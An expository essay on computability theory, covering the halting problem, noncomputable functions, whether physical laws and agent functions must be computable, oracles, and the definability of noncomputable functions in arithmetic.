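# Computability of the world, of agents, and of descriptions of noncomputable functions

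## What it means for a world, an agent or a description to be computable

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which functions a step-by-step procedure can calculate. It dates from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave exact definitions of such a procedure and proved that there are well-defined problems no such procedure can solve. A well-defined function is computable if a single program gives the right output on every input after finitely many steps, and noncomputable if no program does.

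Computability theory began with what a person can work out by rote on paper. Physicists and philosophers have since applied the distinction between computable and noncomputable functions well beyond that. They ask whether the function that governs the physical world is computable, and whether the function that an agent implements must be computable, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. They also ask whether people or machines can describe and reason about a function that no program computes.

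### Functions, descriptions and programs

A function is an assignment of exactly one output to each input in its domain. A description is a finite string in some language that picks out one function, such as "the smallest prime greater than n". A program is also a finite string, but it also gives a method for obtaining each output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, such a method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce a result after finitely many steps, and require no insight and no equipment beyond pencil and paper.

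One function can have many programs. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, Tegmark (2026) writes two programs for multiplication in a tiny language of his own, one for numbers in tally marks and one for numbers in binary. The tally program takes on the order of n² operations, and the binary program takes on the order of (log n)².

We can also know that a function is computable without knowing which program computes it, because computability only requires that such a program exist. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. Let c be the function that outputs 1 on every input if there are infinitely many, and 0 on every input if there are not. Then c is computable, because it is one of two constant functions, and each has a one-line program.

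The standard exact definition of a program comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has an unbounded tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes each rule as four entries: the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, the action to take (write a symbol, leave a blank, or move one square left or right), and the next state. The machine starts with its input on the tape, repeatedly applies the rule that matches its current state and scanned symbol, and halts when no rule matches.

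Turing defended this spare design by considering a human clerk, which is what the word "computer" meant in 1936. A clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, since in an infinite stock some would differ by arbitrarily little. A clerk can also see only a limited number of squares at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing conceded that such arguments ultimately rest on intuition. Better evidence came from rival definitions, such as Church's lambda calculus and the later register machines, which turned out to define the same class of functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains every function a clerk could calculate by rote. It does not settle whether some physical system could compute functions that a clerk could not.

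A Turing machine may run forever on some inputs. The function it computes then has no value at those inputs, and mathematicians call it partial. Each machine's program is a finite list of rules, so one can write it as a string of 0s and 1s, put all the valid strings in order, and number the programs 1, 2, and so on. A program can therefore take another program's number as its input. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reproduces the behaviour of any machine from its description.

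### Four functions

Tegmark uses four functions to ask how well defined a piece of mathematics has to be.

The function P(n), which gives the smallest prime greater than n, is computable. A program can test n+1, n+2 and so on until it finds a prime, and the search always ends because there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved.

T(n) is the smallest twin prime greater than n, where a twin prime is a prime p for which p+2 is also prime. The obvious program is again a search, but for n beyond 2996863034895 × 2^1290000 − 1, the largest twin prime known, nobody knows whether it will stop. Tegmark finds it debatable whether T is well defined. Let T′(n) be the next twin prime after n if there is one, and 0 otherwise. T′ is defined for every n, and it is computable whether or not there are infinitely many twin primes. If there are infinitely many, the search computes it. If there are finitely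 many, a program that contains the whole list and outputs 0 past the end computes it. As with c, we know that a program exists but not which one it is.

The halting function H(m, n) equals 1 if program m eventually stops on input n, and 0 if it runs forever. One or the other must happen, so H has a definite value for every pair, but no program computes it.

D(x) is 2x, where x is a real number. Tegmark ranks D as the worst of the four, noncomputable for almost all inputs, because a typical real number has infinitely many patternless digits, which nobody could feed in or read out. That verdict depends on what computing with real numbers means. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the modern definition, in which a real number is computable if some program, for each n, produces a fraction within 1/2^n of it. All fractions are computable,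 and so are π and e. A program for a function on the reals takes approximations to x and returns approximations to the answer. By this standard doubling is easy, because doubling an approximation to x within 1/2^(n+1) gives 2x within 1/2^n. Tegmark is still right that most real numbers have no finite program that computes them, but that doesn't make doubling noncomputable in the modern sense.

Defining computable numbers by approximations avoids a problem with Turing's own definition, which requires a program to produce the digits one by one. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of adding 0.222… to 0.777…, where a program that reads the digits in turn can never safely write even the first digit of the sum. A later pair of digits may add up to more than nine and carry all the way to the front, which would make 0.9 wrong, or add up to less than nine, which would make 1.0 wrong. Both definitions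 yield the same set of computable numbers, but they differ in what a program can do when it takes such numbers as inputs.

### Why no program computes the halting function

Suppose that some program does compute H. Use it as a subroutine in a new program Q, which takes a single input m and works as follows:

1. Compute H(m, m), which tells whether program m halts when its input is its own number.
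2. If the answer is 1, go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is 0, halt.

Q is a program, so it has a number q in the list. If Q halts on input q, then H(q, q) is 1, so step 2 sends Q into its loop and it does not halt. If Q does not halt on input q, then H(q, q) is 0, so step 3 makes it halt. Both cases are contradictory. The construction of Q assumes only that some program computes H, so no such program exists.

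The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every pair, but people can still settle particular cases. If a program halts, running it for long enough will reveal this. Hamkins and Nenu point out that literal repetition is easy to detect too, since an observer can notice when a machine returns to an earlier configuration. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, as a search for ever larger twin primes might.

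Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can tell which machines keep printing digits forever, and that no machine can tell which ones ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. The now familiar self-referential proof for halting appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

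A single real number between 0 and 1 can also encode H. Once all the pairs of program and input are numbered, its nth binary digit is 1 if the nth pair halts and 0 if it does not. Bédard calls this number χ. This definition describes χ completely, but no program produces its digits.

### Most functions have no program

A counting argument shows that most functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1} are noncomputable, although it does not produce an example. Programs are finite strings, so they can be put in a numbered list, and so can the functions they compute. No list can contain all the functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1}. Given any list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of such functions, define g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). Then g differs from each fₙ at input n, so it is missing from the list. Removing the computable functions, which can be listed, therefore leaves too many functions to list.

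If we apply this argument to the list of computable functions, the resulting function g is not computable. It seems that a program could compute g by finding the nth function, running it on n, and flipping the answer, but Turing showed that the first step is impossible. To find the nth function, a program would have to separate the programs that always give an answer from those that sometimes run forever, and no program can do that. The list exists as a mathematical object, but no program can write it out.

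A language with a finite alphabet has only as many descriptions as there are natural numbers, so most functions have no description in it either. H has a description but no program, and the question about reasoning with noncomputable functions is about functions like H.

The language must be exact. Bédard gives the example of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly cannot be described in twenty or fewer. Ordinary English does not settle which phrases pick something out, and "describable" has no fixed meaning until someone states the language and its rules.

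### Finite domains are always computable

Any function on finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can store the output for each input in a table and look it up. This holds even for H. Restricted to the first million pairs of program and input, H is a string of a million bits, and a program that contains this string computes the restricted function. The program exists whether or not anyone ever learns what the string is.

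So the questions about worlds and agents are nontrivial only if the inputs are unbounded, and the actual world may not meet this condition. Tegmark notes that there is so far no solid experimental evidence that anything infinite exists. He also cites an estimate, from the popular but controversial holographic principle, that our universe can store only about 10^123 bits. A universe with that capacity has at most 2^(10^123) states, so any law that takes each state to the next is a finite table and hence computable. No one could build the table inside the universe it governs, so calling the law computable implies little about what can be done in practice. Arguments about whether physical law is computable are in effect about worlds without such a limit, or about theories that leave it out as an idealisation.

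### Coin flips

Flip a fair coin forever, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With probability one, no program prints the resulting sequence.

The proof uses only the fact that the computable sequences can be put in a list s₁, s₂, s₃, …, which Turing established by giving every machine a number. For any whole number m, the chance that the flips agree with s₁ on the first m+1 places is 1/2^(m+1), the chance that they agree with s₂ on the first m+2 places is 1/2^(m+2), and so on. The chance that the flips match some computable sequence in every place is therefore at most 1/2^(m+1) + 1/2^(m+2) + …, which adds up to 1/2^m. This holds for every m, so the chance is zero.

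Any finite stretch of the flips is still computable, because a program can store it in a lookup table. So a record of a trillion flips is not by itself evidence that the full sequence would be noncomputable. That conclusion assumes that the coin is fair, the flips are independent and the sequence is endless.

### Laws and histories

"The function that governs the world" can refer to different things. It may be a law that takes each state of the world to a later state. It may be the world's whole history, a function that takes each time to the world's state, or to the reading of some instrument, at that time. Or it may be a law that takes the past to probabilities for what comes next. Such a probabilistic law is computable if some program, given any finite past, any possible next outcome and any n, computes the outcome's probability to within 1/2^n.

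A world can have a computable law and a noncomputable history. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. Its law gives heads and tails probability one half each, whatever came before, and a very simple program can compute that. But the sequence of outcomes is noncomputable with probability one. If a physical process such as radioactive decay produces independent random bits without end, then our world almost certainly has a noncomputable history, though its law may still be computable.

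A world's history can be noncomputable even without chance. If time moves in steps, and both the law and the starting state are computable, then the history is computable, because a program can apply the law as many times as needed. But if the starting state is noncomputable, the history can be noncomputable too. For example, a world's state might be a number between 0 and 1, with the law "double it and drop the whole-number part". In binary, each step deletes the leading digit and shifts the rest one place to the left. An instrument that reads the leading digit before every step will report the digits of the starting state in order. If this world starts at χ, the instrument prints out the halting function, although the law itself is computable.

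A noncomputable law can also produce a computable history. Let the states be the natural numbers, and let the law send 0 to 0 and every other n to 1 if the nth pair of program and input halts, and to 0 if it doesn't. This law is noncomputable, but a world that starts at 0 stays there forever, so its history is computable.

### Oracles, and why the three questions come apart

Logicians work out what a noncomputable function would make possible by imagining an oracle, a black box that returns the function's values on request. Turing introduced the idea in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), where he said nothing about the oracle's nature except that it "cannot be a machine". His oracle machine follows an ordinary table of rules except in one special state. In that state, the oracle answers a yes-or-no question, and the answer determines which of two states the machine enters next.

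With an oracle for H, for instance, anyone could write a correct program for T′ today. The program would ask the oracle whether the search for a twin prime above n ever halts, then run the search if it does and output 0 if it does not. But Turing applied his diagonal argument to machines with oracles and found a problem that none of them solves. Logicians then built on this result to rank degrees of noncomputability.

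People can use oracles in their reasoning without believing that any exist, so they can reason about things the world may not contain. H can be described in one sentence whatever the laws of physics turn out to be.

A computable agent can exist in a noncomputable world. If the temperature of a room follows endless coin flips, its history is noncomputable, but the thermostat in the room still runs a trivial program. Noncomputable physics would not guarantee a noncomputable agent either, since the noncomputable part of the law might lie where no device ever reaches it, as in the world that stays at 0. However, if a world that moves in steps has a computable law and a computable starting state, then everything an agent inside it does is computable too. This does not settle whether the whole agent function is computable, because that function maps every possible history of inputs to an action,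 including the infinitely many histories that never happen.

The proof about Q is a finite text, and a program can check a formal version of it line by line. A fully computable agent can therefore establish a fact about H, even though it cannot compute H(m, n) for every pair.

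## Why the function an agent implements must be computable

The proof that no program computes H limits agents only if some program could do whatever an agent does. The main argument that a program could do this starts from Turing's (1936) analysis of a person calculating by rule, which he used to justify his definition of a machine. That analysis is about people calculating by rule, so extending it to agents takes further steps.

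### Turing's clerk, premise by premise

Turing imagines a clerk who writes symbols on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book. He thinks the two-dimensional layout is only a convenience, so he gives the clerk a single strip of squares. He then makes several assumptions about how the clerk works.

The clerk uses only finitely many different symbols. This is only a slight restriction, since the clerk can use strings of symbols in place of new ones. For instance, we normally read the string 17 as a single symbol.

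The clerk can take in at most a fixed number B of squares at once, and needs several looks to read anything longer. Turing points out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

Only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind matter to the calculation. If there were infinitely many, some would be so close together that the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who seems to need a more complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead.

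The clerk also changes things only locally. Turing splits the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. Each one either changes a single symbol on an observed square or shifts the clerk's attention to a square within L squares of one already observed. A clerk who jumps straight to a distant marked place, such as a numbered theorem in a long paper, still fits this description. If the marks are single symbols, there are only finitely many of them, and Turing counts the marked squares as observed. If the marks are long numbers, as in Theorem 157767733443477, the clerk has to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil, and a machine can do that too.

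Finally, the clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view together determine the next operation and the next state of mind.

With s symbols (counting the blank) and k states of mind, the clerk can face at most k × s^B situations. Each situation determines one operation from a finite stock and the next state of mind. So a finite table can describe everything the clerk does, and a machine with one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind can follow that table. Turing's standard machine looks at one square at a time, but it can mark the B squares, visit them in turn, and store what it finds in its internal state, which requires only finitely many extra states.

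Suppose a clerk is adding two long numbers whose digits alternate along the strip. The clerk looks at one digit from each number at a time, and the only relevant state of mind is whether there is a 1 to carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 situations, plus a few for the blanks at the end. If the digits are 7 and 8 and there is a 1 to carry, the clerk writes 6 over one of them, keeps carrying 1, and moves on to the next pair. About 200 rules are therefore enough to add numbers of any length.

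For readers who may distrust talk of states of mind, Turing offers a version of the argument without it. Suppose the clerk keeps stopping work, forgetting everything, and coming back later. Before each break, the clerk must leave a note with instructions for continuing. If the clerk does only one step per sitting, each note must contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note, which is just a string of symbols, then replaces the state of mind.

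### How much the analysis proves

The step from these premises to the machine is mathematics, but logicians disagree about whether the whole argument is a proof. Turing thought it was not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1954 that a closely related claim should be supported by propaganda rather than proof, because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". Emil Post, who independently developed nearly the same model in 1936, called such a claim a working hypothesis. In the paper that Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability*, he complains that calling the hypothesis a definition hides a discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers, and that this discovery needs "continual verification".

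The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that the Church-Turing thesis can be proved. He treats a calculation as a deduction, in which each step follows logically from the instructions. If first-order logic, the standard language for formal proofs, can express every such deduction, then Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of each result, and a Turing machine can find that proof by searching through all possible proofs. But Kripke has to assume that first-order logic is expressive enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing might have counted this assumption as another appeal to intuition.

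The logician Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's premises into axioms and proved that Turing machines can reproduce any system that satisfies them. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, builds on these axioms but argues that no mathematical proof can decide the Church–Turing thesis. This seems right to the extent that Sieg's theorem covers whatever satisfies the axioms, and no theorem can show that a particular clerk or animal does. We can work out by conceptual analysis which features of a thing would make its function computable, but we have to examine the thing to find out whether it has them.

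### Agent functions and agent programs

Turing's clerk gets the whole problem at the start, whereas an agent has to act while new inputs keep arriving. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the usual vocabulary in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one instant. The agent function maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action, and the agent program produces those actions on a physical system.

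Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. A table of this agent function has 4 rows for single percepts, 16 for sequences of two, 64 for sequences of three, and so on without end. The program that implements the function is a couple of lines long and looks only at the latest percept.

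Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the link between program and function exact. An architecture M is a device that runs a program l one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program, the agent's current internal state and the current percept, and produces a new internal state and an action:

M(l, state, percept) = (new state, action)

Agent(l, M) is the agent function that results from running l on M for every possible percept sequence. If M is computable and the initial state is a finite record, this agent function is computable too. A program can find the action for a history of t percepts by applying M to the initial state and the first percept, then to the resulting state and the second percept, and so on through the history. It returns the last action. Each application of M takes finitely many instructions, because M runs for only one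 time step per percept. Justifying the assumption that M is computable requires Turing's premises.

Russell and Subramanian then define the agent functions that are feasible on a given machine:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is much stricter than computability because it requires the right output at the right time, not just eventually. Suppose a personal computer plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. Chess is a finite game, so a program can find the best move by searching every line of play to its end. But Russell and Subramanian say that such a program may take 10^50 times too long, and while it searches it takes what they call a null action. The agent function it implements is therefore one that does nothing until it loses on time, rather than one that plays the best move in time.

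### A green button and a red button

Russell and Norvig (2010), in their *Instructor's Manual*, use the halting problem to show that some agent functions have no program that implements them. In their example, an agent receives a number m and must press a green button if program m halts on input m, or a red button if it runs forever.

The agent could run program m and press green if the program halts. It would then be right about every program that halts, but it would wait forever on all the others. If it gave up after a billion steps and pressed red, it would be wrong about every program that halts later. While running program m, it could also search for a proof that the program runs forever, which would get more cases right.

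None of these strategies gets every case right. By adapting the proof about Q, we can construct a case where any given agent that runs a program fails. Let D be a program that takes a number m and simulates the agent receiving m. If the simulated agent presses green, D goes into an endless loop. If the simulated agent presses red, D halts. Until one of these happens, D keeps simulating. D has a number d in the list of programs, so give the agent d:

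1. If the agent presses green, D loops on input d, and the right button was red.
2. If the agent presses red, D halts on input d, and the right button was green.
3. If the agent never presses anything, D simulates it forever and never halts, so the agent should have pressed red.

An agent that never presses the wrong button must therefore press no button on d. The task requires a noncomputable agent function, but any agent that runs a program implements a computable one.

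### Finite lives

Every real agent receives only finitely many percepts before it breaks down or dies. If there are finitely many possible percepts and the agent lasts at most T steps, its agent function is a finite table, and every finite table is computable. So the claim that agents must implement computable functions looks trivial.

Choosing the right button is trivial for agents with a fixed maximum lifespan, since a stored table could hold the answer for every m they will ever receive. Turing discusses a similar case, a sequence whose nth digit records whether machine number n keeps printing digits forever. No machine computes this sequence, but he thought it possible that people could calculate any given number of its digits, though not by one uniform process. He writes that after enough digits "an essentially new method is necessary in order to obtain more figures".

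Memory size limits a short-lived agent more tightly than computability does. Russell and Subramanian mention a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which is 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. An agent that receives one bit at each step, chooses between two actions, and lives for 26 steps has 2^27 − 2 possible histories, and therefore 2^(2^27 − 2) possible agent functions. There are far more of these functions than programs, so the computer can't implement most of them, even though they are all computable.

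The claim that the function an agent implements must be computable is informative only if it concerns the rule the agent follows, including what the agent would do if percepts kept arriving forever. We idealise in the same way when we say that a pocket calculator implements addition, even though it will wear out after finitely many sums.

### Agents that flip coins

Suppose an agent flips a fair coin at every step and moves left or right accordingly. If it goes on forever, its sequence of actions is noncomputable with probability one. But its percepts do not determine its actions, so it does not have an agent function in the original sense. *Intelligent Agents* notes in a footnote that, for an agent that randomises, we would have to try each percept sequence many times to identify the probability of each action. The natural agent function for such an agent maps percept sequences to probabilities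 of actions. With a fair coin, these probabilities are computable. The agent can use only a finite number of flips in a finite number of steps, so a program can go through every possible sequence of flips and count how many lead to each action.

Random bits don't let an agent compute anything it otherwise couldn't. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, 1956) proves, put in terms of infinite sequences, that a machine with a fair coin can produce a particular sequence with positive probability only if an ordinary machine can produce it without a coin.

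To see why, suppose a machine with a coin has a nonzero chance of writing out all the values of H correctly. Then there is some finite run of opening flips after which its chance of success is above two thirds. An ordinary program can have that run built in. To find the nth value of H, the program simulates the machine on all possible continuations of the run, until continuations with more than half of the total probability agree on the nth value. They will eventually agree, and on the correct value, because continuations with more than two thirds of the probability give that value. So an ordinary program would compute H, which is impossible.

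The theorem also holds for a biased coin if its probability of heads is a computable number. If the probability is noncomputable, the coin can let an agent compute a noncomputable function. Suppose it lands heads with probability χ, the number whose binary digits encode the halting function. An agent could estimate χ by counting heads, and on the order of 4^n flips would reveal about n binary digits. It could then answer halting questions correctly with high probability. The answers would come from the bias, which acts as a very slow oracle, rather than from the randomness of the flips.

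### Neural networks with exact weights

In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a class of neural networks that can compute more than Turing machines can. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and limits the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The units repeatedly pass these values to one another. If all the weights are fractions, the networks compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, but if the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can, given enough time, decide any yes-or-no question about finite strings, including questions that no Turing machine can decide.

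They can do this because one weight can store infinitely many answers. If a weight encodes the digits of χ, the network can extract them one at a time and look up whether a given program halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the Turing machine, proposed by Fred Abramson in 1971, that uses the same method. Each square of its tape can hold any real number, though the model doesn't specify how to store one.

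Turing's premises rule out both devices, since they have infinitely many symbols or states that differ by arbitrarily little. Noise gives a physical reason to accept those premises. The thousandth binary digit of a weight changes it by at most 1/2^1000, so a disturbance much larger than that destroys the information in that digit. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that if the values in such a network are even slightly noisy and its answers must still be reliable, it can do no more than a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory and no tape, so it is much less powerful than a Turing machine.

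Getting the right weight is also a problem, because a computable training procedure that starts from computable numbers produces only computable weights. Szabó reports an earlier proof that the artificial neural networks people study satisfy Sieg's axioms, so Turing machines can reproduce them.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematicians

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. For any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that the system can't prove, but we seem able to see that it is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and restated it in terms of whether computations halt.

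The agent with the two buttons shows how Penrose's version works. If the agent never presses the wrong button, it presses neither button when it receives d, so D never halts on input d. We can therefore work out that the correct button is red, but the agent can't. Penrose argues that if we can outdo every reliable program in this way, we can't be running a program ourselves.

But we know that D runs forever only if we know that the agent never makes a mistake. A program can also prove that D runs forever if the agent never makes a mistake. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the corresponding point about Gödel's theorem in 1960. We can prove only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. If the agent assumed that it never makes a mistake and pressed red, D would halt and the agent would be wrong.

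So to apply the argument to herself, a mathematician must know that the program she supposedly runs has no errors. It is hard to see how she could know this. Gottlob Frege was confident in his logical system for years before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. She may not even be able to find out which program she supposedly runs. It also doesn't help the argument that she can answer a question on which some particular agent fails. A second program can do the same by storing "red" as its answer for d, and that program will fail on another question.

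None of this shows that a mathematician's agent function is computable. It shows that Gödel's theorem is compatible with its being so.

### The physical premise

Penrose concluded that the brain must exploit some physical process that no program can simulate. Even if his argument is wrong, some agent's body might exploit such a process. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what a human clerk could calculate by following rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a machine's basic operations might include some that no clerk could perform.

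Turing's student Robin Gandy analyzed computation by machines in 1980. According to Szabó, Gandy replaced the cognitive limits of the clerk with physical limits on devices, and allowed many parts of a device to change at once. His conditions cover Conway's Game of Life, in which all the cells of a grid update together. Machines that meet his conditions compute only computable functions, but whether every physical device meets them is a question about physics.

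Even if physics were noncomputable, an agent's function could still be computable. Suppose the agent's body has a fixed, finite number of states that affect its behaviour, there are finitely many percepts, and each pair of state and percept always leads to the same next state and action. The agent's rule is then a finite table, so its agent function is computable whatever physics determines the table's entries. To compute H, a body would have to break one of these conditions. It might have an organ that responds to the whole of m at once, however long m is, or one with an unlimited number of internal states, like the network with χ as a weight. It might also make random choices with noncomputable probabilities, like the coin with bias χ.

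The claim that an agent must implement a computable function therefore depends on a physical assumption. The agent must either have finitely many relevant states that change by fixed rules, or, if its memory can grow without limit, have memory that grows and changes in ways a program can simulate. Digital computers satisfy this by design. The assumption is reasonable for brains because they are noisy and limited in size, but it cannot be proved by analyzing the concept of calculation.

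### An agent with an oracle

Suppose an oracle sends an agent the digits of χ one after another, and the agent prints each digit as it arrives. The agent's sequence of actions is noncomputable, but its agent function, which always outputs the latest percept, is simple and computable. This function also covers histories that the oracle never sends. For example, if the agent received only zeros, it would print only zeros. So a noncomputable sequence of actions does not show that the agent function is noncomputable.

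The agent can also use the oracle. When it receives m, it asks whether program m halts on input m and presses the green or red button according to the reply. It now gets every case right, and its program is still trivial. D no longer defeats it, because D is an ordinary program and cannot simulate the oracle's replies.

Which function this agent implements depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the oracle is part of the environment, its replies are percepts, and the agent function is computable. If the oracle is part of the agent, the only percept is m, the only actions are the button presses, and the agent function is noncomputable. The physical events are the same in both cases. *Intelligent Agents* describes the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", which suggests that we may draw the boundary wherever it is useful.

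The choice of boundary affects computability only if one of the parts is noncomputable. For example, a clerk can keep intermediate results in memory or on paper, and counting the paper as part of the clerk makes no difference to computability. Turing notes that a computable function of a computable function is computable, so joining computable parts never produces a noncomputable whole.

In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a discussion on a logic mailing list, Dai (2009) raised a version of this problem for Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to everything it might observe, and revises those probabilities only in response to evidence. Dai asked what would happen if a person used noncomputable physics to "start thinking uncomputable thoughts" and so came to have a noncomputable prior. He first thought that a Bayesian agent could not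 do the same, because it isn't supposed to change its prior. He then suggested that the agent could build an external hypercomputer, a device that computes noncomputable functions, and that the two together might count as an extended agent with a noncomputable prior, but he left the matter open.

This works at least in simple cases. Suppose the agent repeatedly receives one bit from the oracle and then one bit from an ordinary instrument. Its prior assigns probability 0.9 to each instrument reading matching the oracle bit just before it. That prior is computable, and the agent never changes it. If we count the oracle as part of the agent, only the instrument readings are percepts. Suppose also that the oracle sends the digits of χ. The extended agent then assigns probability 0.9 to the nth reading being the nth digit of χ. Multiplying its successive predictions gives a probability for every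 finite sequence of readings, and these probabilities define a prior over the readings. This prior is noncomputable, because the digits of χ could be computed from it.

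## Proofs about functions that can be defined but not computed

A computer that cannot compute the halting function H can still store an exact definition of it. The definition is a single formula of arithmetic, and people and programs can prove theorems from it.

### A formula for the halting function

The language of first-order arithmetic has symbols for 0, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and "less than". It also has variables for natural numbers, and the logical terms "not", "and", "or", "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A formula defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the numbers in that set. For example, ∃y (y + y = x) defines the even numbers.

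To define H, we need a formula T(m, n, s) that is true when s encodes a complete record of program m running on input n until it halts. Such a record is a finite list of snapshots, each giving the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state. We can code each snapshot as a number, so the record becomes a finite list of numbers. But the language has variables only for numbers, not for lists.

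Kurt Gödel solved this problem with remainders. For instance, the numbers 80 and 2 encode the list 2, 0, 3. Adding 1 to each of the first three multiples of 2 gives 3, 5 and 7, and dividing 80 by these leaves remainders 2, 0 and 3. A suitable pair exists for every finite list, and we can pack the pair into one number s. Remainders are easy to express in the language: dividing b by d leaves remainder r if r < d and ∃q (b = q × d + r).

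T(m, n, s) then puts three conditions on the list that s encodes. It must begin with program m about to start on input n, each later snapshot must follow from the one before it by the machine's rules, and no rule may apply to the last one. Since a universal machine can run every program from its number, one formula about that machine's rules covers every m. The definition of H is then:

H(m, n) = h if and only if (h = 1 and ∃s T(m, n, s)) or (h = 0 and not ∃s T(m, n, s))

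This formula is a finite string even when we write it out in the basic symbols, so a computer can store, copy and send it. But it isn't a program for H, because ∃s puts no limit on how far to look for s. A search will find s if it exists and will otherwise run forever.

### What we can prove from the definition

Some theorems about H relate its values to one another. Let p be a program that runs m on its input and then, if m halts, runs k on the same input. Then H(p, n) = H(m, n) × H(k, n). If q instead runs m and k side by side and halts when either halts, then H(q, n) is the larger of H(m, n) and H(k, n). These equations hold for all m, k and n, including those for which nobody knows any of the values.

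Another theorem limits how much information the values of H contain. For any thousand pairs of program and input, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to determine which pairs halt. The number that halt is between 0 and 1,000, so ten binary digits can state it. Once we know this number, we can run all thousand side by side until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt. No program can supply the ten digits for every such list, since we could use it to compute H.

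Suppose a program prints exactly the numbers with a certain property, in some order. Let a be a program that takes n, checks this list as it is printed, and halts if n appears. Then n has the property exactly when H(a, n) = 1, so we could use an oracle for H to decide whether a number has any such property. In 1944 Emil Post asked whether some of these decision problems are noncomputable but easier than H. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the 1950s that some are.

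Proofs can also establish individual values of H, but only the halting cases are always provable. If program m halts on input n, the record of its run is a finite proof that it does. If m runs forever, a given set of axioms may not prove it. Suppose a program could recognise the axioms in some set, and the set proved only truths, including every true statement of the form "m never halts on n". We could then compute H by running m on n while searching for a proof that it never halts, because either the run would end or the search would find a proof. Since no program computes H, any set of axioms that a program can recognise and that proves only truths must fail to prove some true statements of this form.

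### Adding quantifiers

The words "for all" and "there exists" are called quantifiers. "Program m halts on input n" needs one of them, in front of a condition that a program can check. Some other questions about programs need more:

| Problem | Definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Program m halts on input n | ∃s T(m, n, s) | Σ₁ |
| Program m runs forever on input n | ∀s not T(m, n, s) | Π₁ |
| Program m halts on only finitely many inputs | ∃u ∀n ∀s (if n > u, then not T(m, n, s)) | Σ₂ |
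| Program m halts on every input | ∀n ∃s T(m, n, s) | Π₂ |

Σ means the definition starts with "there exists", and Π means it starts with "for all". The subscript counts the blocks of quantifiers, where neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form one block. This ranking is called the arithmetical hierarchy, and Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed it in papers beginning in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020).

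Ordinary mathematical questions can have these forms too. For example, a program can take n and search for a twin prime greater than n. This program halts on every input exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes.

A problem is computable exactly when it has both a Σ₁ definition and a Π₁ definition. A program can use the Σ₁ definition to search for evidence of "yes" and the Π₁ definition to search for a counterexample, which is evidence of "no". If it runs both searches side by side, one of them must succeed.

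Kleene proved that each level contains problems that the levels below it lack. We can number the Σₖ formulas that have one free variable, and a single Σₖ formula S(i, x) is true exactly when formula number i is true of x. The formula "not S(x, x)" is Πₖ and defines a set of numbers. If some Σₖ formula, with number j, defined the same set, then S(j, j) would be true exactly when it was false. So this set has a Πₖ definition but no Σₖ definition.

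### Oracles and the jump

An oracle for H would help determine whether program m halts on every input, but would not settle it. A program with this oracle could check whether m halts on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on. If m fails to halt on some input, the program will find that input and stop, but if m halts on every input, the program will keep checking forever.

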